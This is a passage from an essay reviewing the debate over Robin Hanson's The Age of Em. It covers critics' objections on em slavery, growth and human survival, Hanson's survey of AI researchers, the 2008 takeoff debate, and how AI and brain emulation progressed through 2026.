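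A commenter on the slavery post argued more persuasively that if free ems earn barely more than they cost to run, an owner would gain almost nothing by taking their wages and could easily spend more than that on monitoring them. Slavery would then be profitable only if fear made ems noticeably more productive. Caplan's main evidence that fear would do this, at least in skilled work, was the Soviet bomb, which he admitted was "just one example".

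Hanson had a stronger reply on docility. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he tried to state Caplan's view as Caplan would, and Caplan graded the attempt in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*. Caplan explained that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend resources scaring them. Hanson answered that docility could matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers. Slaves would also be at a disadvantage, he argued, if owners had to give up creativity and initiative to get docility.

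Part of the disagreement was about why people are treated decently now. Caplan thought sympathy was a large part of the reason, and he expected people to feel so little sympathy for ems that they would treat ems much like video game characters. Hanson thought efficiency explains more. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he compared Caplan with Alexander, who feared that growing competition would squeeze out art, philosophy and love. Hanson said he had expected this fear from non-economists and was surprised to find it in a libertarian colleague.

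### Growth and human survival

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". The book supports the claim with the history of growth modes and the example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long to make, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Caplan replied that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

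Hanson said that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that a city or nation might remove the obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the chance of such growth at one in a million even if ems arrived, and predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree.

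The earlier jumps show that growth can speed up enormously, so one in a million seems far too low. They are much less informative about whether the next doubling time would be a month or five years. Since the em economy would mostly produce what ems run on, the forecast depends on how fast ems could build more chip factories and power stations. A printer that makes some of its own parts is weak evidence of how fast that could happen.

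Caplan also disputed the claim that ems would leave human property alone. He argued that because ems live through millennia in one human year, even a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation per em generation adds up to about 40 percent a year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, but at Hanson's typical em speed of 1,000 times human, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be only 40. The risk would then be about 18 percent in one year and 33 percent over two. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent, but small risks clearly add up quickly at these speeds.

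Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantees. Caplan asked again whether the argument was wrong, and if so, why. After their Soho Forum debate in October, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had admitted to a 30 percent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" but was not sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30 percent is high given that he usually compared humans in the em era to pensioners.

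### The moral objection

Nikola Danaylov, who hosts the interview series on Singularity Weblog, had been arguing with Hanson about ems for years. In *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, Danaylov (2013) asked whether an early draft was social science or "extremist politics in disguise". He objected to giving faster ems more votes, to privatising law and to deleting ems who could not pay for their storage, which he compared to shooting people who fall behind on the rent. He argued that no social science could justify these measures, because they are ethical and political choices.

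Danaylov did not change his mind after reading the finished book. Introducing another interview on 13 October 2016, he called it "the best worst book" he had read in a very long while. He liked Hanson and the writing, but he thought the em world was an "efficiency utopia" where citizenship is for sale, leisure is taxed and ems live to work. He wrote that economics and technology can show how to do something but should not determine what to do or why.

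Hanson usually answered that he was describing the em world, not recommending it. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to judge him mainly on the scope and accuracy of his forecasts and much less on how they valued the outcome. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a forecast of low wages as a wish for them. It works less well for voting rules and the sale of citizenship, which depend on political choices as well as supply and demand. Caplan, who shares much of Hanson's politics, complained that Hanson kept presenting the em world favourably and retreated to pure description when challenged.

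Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked whether society should allow the transition to ems at all. George Mason University's press list dates his review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, to March 2017. Hanson wanted his baseline to inform choices like this one. But on his timetable, the transition would take five or ten years and the whole era would last one or two, so humans would have to decide before seeing much of the em era and would have little time to reconsider.

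### Can so detailed a forecast be reliable?

In a description of its June event that Bailey quoted, Cato asked what anyone can know about the future and "with what degree of reliability". It advised people who found ems far-fetched to consider how sure they were of their own predictions, which is good advice but does not make Hanson's predictions more reliable.

As a test, Hanson asked how his forecasts would compare if many tenured social scientists applied standard theory to the em scenario and made as many forecasts as they could. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy. He said that everything depends on which people employers copy, and that no standard theory covers that. If employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them, he said, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson could not see why, since he thought docile ems would still multiply quickly,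 live in cities limited by traffic and notice signal delays.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to choose pages from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and he concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the 23 statements Caplan had picked. He set four aside, two of them as misreadings, and found that Caplan had accepted 7 of the other 19, which made Hanson 63% wrong. Half of the 12 disagreements came from Caplan's view that ems would be like robots. Without that view, Caplan would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

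Both men scored the forecasts against theory and their own judgment because no ems exist to test them. Their scoring is still useful because it shows which errors would occur together. Danaylov hoped that the em world was as unlikely as Hanson's own estimate of one in 1,000, but in Wescott's profile that figure was roughly the chance of every prediction coming true. A forecaster who makes 100 independent predictions, each 90 percent likely, has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting them all right but should still expect to get 90 right. Hanson's predictions are not independent, however. Many assume that ems will have ordinary human personalities and some freedom to act on them. If that is wrong, much of his sociology would be wrong too, but his arithmetic on cooling and signal delays would still hold.

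## Whether brain copies or other AI would come first

The Age of Em assumes that ems arrive before any other machine that can do nearly every human job cheaply. Hanson thought this likely enough to plan for, though not certain. He told Klein that ems were one of the standard ways people might reach human-level AI in the next century. In the Provo talk he described two others. Programmers could keep improving software as they had for 70 years, or someone could discover a grand theory of intelligence that made the job much easier. He was sceptical about the grand theory, so his case for ems rested on a comparison with ordinary software. He thought ordinary software would take centuries, while the three technologies for making ems might take one century.

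### The survey of AI researchers

Hanson's estimate for software began at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recalled that the most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences as true and about 8 percent as describing something important in the video. He guessed that his own area, AI based on probability, had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in 20 years, and that progress had not sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

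Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met at talks and workshops what share of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years. He wanted them to judge the field as people had conceived it at the start of that period, since hindsight would favour whatever had gone well. The table combines his notes with AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts.

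| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability methods | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
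| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years |
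| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | No answer |

At a constant pace, a field that covers 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would take 200 years to cover all of it, and a field that covers 5 percent would take 400. Subtracting the 20 years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years. In the book, Hanson added that only half of the subfields would have reached human level by then. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably need most of them to do so, and would therefore take longer.

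### How much the survey can support

Hanson's sample was about 15 people. Open Philanthropy, one of his funders, reviewed the existing surveys in 2016 and described his respondents as people he "happened to ask". It preferred Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

A larger test came the same year, when AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how far their subfield had come since they entered it. The group's *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers at a constant rate. (HLAI is human-level AI.)

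| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

When AI Impacts asked Hanson about the gap in 2020, he pointed out that he had questioned only people with at least 20 years in their field. This is a good but limited defence. Veterans in the larger survey did estimate much slower progress, and their median of 142 years would still leave time for ems to come first if ems took a century. But there were only eight such veterans, and their median is less than half of Hanson's. They may also have estimated slower progress because their careers included the early decades, when progress was slow.

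The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. In Provo in April 2017, Hanson said that researchers typically reported "no noticeable acceleration". Of the nine answers about pace on his list by then, four were that progress was speeding up, three that it was unchanged, and two that it was slowing down. Three of the four dated the speedup to the last few years. In AI Impacts' survey, 67 percent of respondents reported acceleration.

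Even modest acceleration greatly changes the answer. If a field covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years while its pace doubled every decade, and that doubling continued, it would cover the rest in about 39 years, compared with 380 at a constant average pace. There was also a specific reason to expect the pace to change. In the autumn of 2012, soon after Hanson's first post, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and money and researchers began moving into that method.

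Hanson responded in the book to the argument that more money would speed up progress, writing that extra research funding usually produces a much less than proportional increase. When Scott Alexander checked the citation for his Slate Star Codex review, he found a paper on government funding and crop yields that did not cover other fields or private funding.

The extrapolation also assumes that human-level AI will arrive when enough separate subfields have each finished. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills. If they are right, slow progress in knowledge representation would matter little, because a method from another subfield could make it unnecessary.

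Hanson knew that AI researchers, asked directly for a date, usually said less than 50 years. According to AI Impacts' notes on his views, he discounted this because people give different dates when asked a different question, such as when most workers will lose their jobs, and because they are overconfident about anything abstract and far away. The first reason has some support, since AI Impacts also got inconsistent dates when it varied the wording. But both are reasons to distrust long-range forecasts in general, including a forecast of ems within a century.

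### The case for emulation

Hanson had no survey on emulation. Alexander complained that he set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers but, as far as Alexander could tell, never asked a neuroscientist when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. The book cites a few hopeful futurists instead. Only one person on Hanson's list, Meese, studied how people see, and he reported 5 percent progress and a slowdown. Hanson could reply that Meese was judging how well scientists understand vision, and that emulation doesn't require this understanding. That reply depends on whether people can copy a brain without understanding it, a point on which Jones had criticized him.

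Alexander also doubted that anyone can forecast technology so far ahead. Most of the successful forecasts Hanson cited covered only the next 10 to 30 years. The exception was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later, which predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

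The evidence from simulated animals was discouraging in 2016. The OpenWorm team, which was trying to simulate a worm with about 300 neurons, was reluctant to claim much resemblance to the living animal. A $1.3 billion European project to simulate part of a rat's brain had become a notorious failure, though Alexander conceded that politics was partly to blame. He wrote that upload researchers were "still struggling to make a worm that will wriggle" while AI programs were beating chess grandmasters.

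Alexander's more general argument was that engineers usually build something new before they understand the biological version. Cars do not have muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. But engineers could design an engine because they knew what it had to do and knew enough physics to work out how to do it. Hanson's whole reason for copying brains was that nobody knew how to design a mind this way. Alexander's examples show that copying is often the harder route, but not that there is an easier way to build a mind.

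A middle possibility was an AI that used some of the brain's methods but had nobody's memories or personality. Researchers working towards ems would have good models of brain cells and detailed maps of brain regions long before they had a working person, and they might learn enough from these to build one. Bostrom had discussed this in his 2014 book Superintelligence as neuromorphic AI. Such an AI would need less detail than an em, so it could come first even if Hanson was right about everything else. That would undermine most of his forecast, which assumed that the workers had human psychology. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor made a closely related criticism on 24 May 2016, saying that Hanson's most uncertain assumptions were those about human-level intelligence being hard to understand.

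### Would it matter if ems came first?

Alexander thought that ems might not stay human for long even if they arrived before other AI. Employers could give them the simulated equivalent of stimulants, since an em has no body to harm and could be restored from a backup if something went wrong. They could also take control of an em's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes an activity feel worthwhile, so that the em wanted only to do its job. An economy of such workers would hardly differ from one with no people in it.

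Alexander developed that idea in *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up on Slate Star Codex. It keeps Hanson's assumptions that AI is hard, that growth is fast and that there is no early intelligence explosion, but drops the human-like ems. Software replaces workers, then managers, then investors. In the simplest case, a mining company buys steel and makes robots, a steel company buys the robots and makes steel, and the two could trade and expand forever without any human wanting the result. Alexander did not expect this to happen either, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it.

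In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said he claimed less expertise on how likely ems were to come first than on what would follow if they did. He spent the post on whether em lives would be valuable. He thought Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that people who neglect office politics often lose out to those who don't. He thought Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, was the kind of person an em economy would copy without changing.

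A commenter on the post replied that an altered em needing 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry, so research into altering ems would be very profitable. Hanson would find this hard to dispute, because his own wage argument depends on employers pursuing that kind of saving. Useful human habits might survive, but only until someone finds a cheaper substitute.

### The takeoff debate and AI risk

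In 2008, long before the book, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, then his fellow blogger on Overcoming Bias, about fast local takeoff, the idea that one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own design might use each improvement to find the next, and so go very quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Hanson thought one team was unlikely to outgrow everybody else, because progress comes from many small innovations in many places, which competitors copy, buy and build on.

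In 2016, Hanson was still skeptical of a sudden jump in machine intelligence. In a passage of The Age of Em that Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that the scenario "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander was a little offended and argued that such a jump is no stranger than civilization passing from humans to ems within a year or two.

Hanson explained his reasoning most fully in *Episode 60* of the podcast Voices in AI, recorded around 2018. He said innovation comes in lumps, a few large and very many small, and that most progress is in the small ones. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large lump. But large lumps had appeared at irregular intervals for 70 years, and he saw no sign that they were becoming larger or more frequent.

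Hanson thought that if no single project can get far ahead of the rest, people have time to see problems coming, and the main risk is that they will lose their wages without owning anything. So he compared preparing for AI to buying flood insurance before the rain. He told Horgan that he would worry about a particular military technology only if it tended to make wars more frequent or harmful, and that he did not see this in AI yet. According to AI Impacts' notes, he thought AI risk took up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future.

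The argument is less reassuring when applied to Hanson's own scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review in 2016, observed that after a year or two of ems somebody would build superhuman AI from scratch anyway. The builders would be ems in fierce competition, some of them altered to have strange values. Having ems first would delay the problem that worried Yudkowsky by only a couple of calendar years, though the ems would have a thousand or more subjective years to work on it.

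### What has happened since

Around 2018, Hanson still thought ems would probably arrive before ordinary software as good as people. He thought AI would most likely go through another "winter", a period when interest and funding collapse. He advised a hypothetical student thinking of leaving a degree for machine learning to "buy low, sell high", but added that the skills would be useful anyway.

No AI winter came, and by late 2026 trained models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They had also settled famous open problems in mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes AI completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. It also cites the research group METR's measurements of how long a task takes a person when an AI succeeds at it half the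 time. In 2025 that length doubled roughly every three and a half months, which is about elevenfold over a year.

Hanson's typical rate would have brought a field only 3.5 to 7 percentage points closer to human ability between 2012 and 2026. Even Cardie's much faster rate for language would have taken that field only a third of the way by now. Models that translate, write programs and answer difficult questions across most subjects are clearly further along. The constant-rate forecast was far too low, and the recent acceleration that Kelley, Kautz and Legault reported was a better guide to later progress.

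Some forecasters have also moved their dates closer. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that staff surveyed at the AI company Anthropic estimated the speed-up in coding at 4 times, compared with 1.25 times seven months earlier, though they probably overestimate it.

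Emulation has also advanced, but it started much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers turned the map into a simulation that treated every neuron as the same simple unit, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This is modest support for Hanson, because the simulation's accuracy came largely from the wiring, without a detailed theory of how the fly's brain functions. But the simulated brain did not learn, which an em would have to do to hold a job. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the animal's brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain, which has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

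Hanson was largely right that people would not soon understand minds well enough to design one by hand, but he wrongly concluded that copying a brain was the likely shortcut. Engineers turned out to be able to train capable machines without understanding how they work. They set up a large network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and adjust it automatically until it performs well on enormous amounts of data. On Voices in AI, Hanson had mentioned machine learning only as one possible part of the slow route through ordinary software.

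His argument against a fast local takeoff has held up better than his predictions about timing. Progress has been very fast, but several companies have stayed close to one another, and no project has overtaken the rest of the world. He has often defended his position. George Mason University's press list has more than 20 entries on AI risk between November 2022 and August 2023, including conversations with Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and an article titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

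He also still gives talks about ems. The Foresight Institute, which promotes work on future technologies, lists his 2023 talk "What if Cheap Emulations?" at a workshop on whole brain emulation, and he gave The Age of Em talk at its Puerto Rico meeting in 2026. His forecast depends on ems arriving before other AI displaces people from nearly all jobs. Trained models have not yet done that, so ems could still come first. But AI progress would have to stall for decades while brain scanning and cell modelling continued, or trained AI would have to speed up emulation research enormously before it could do most other work.
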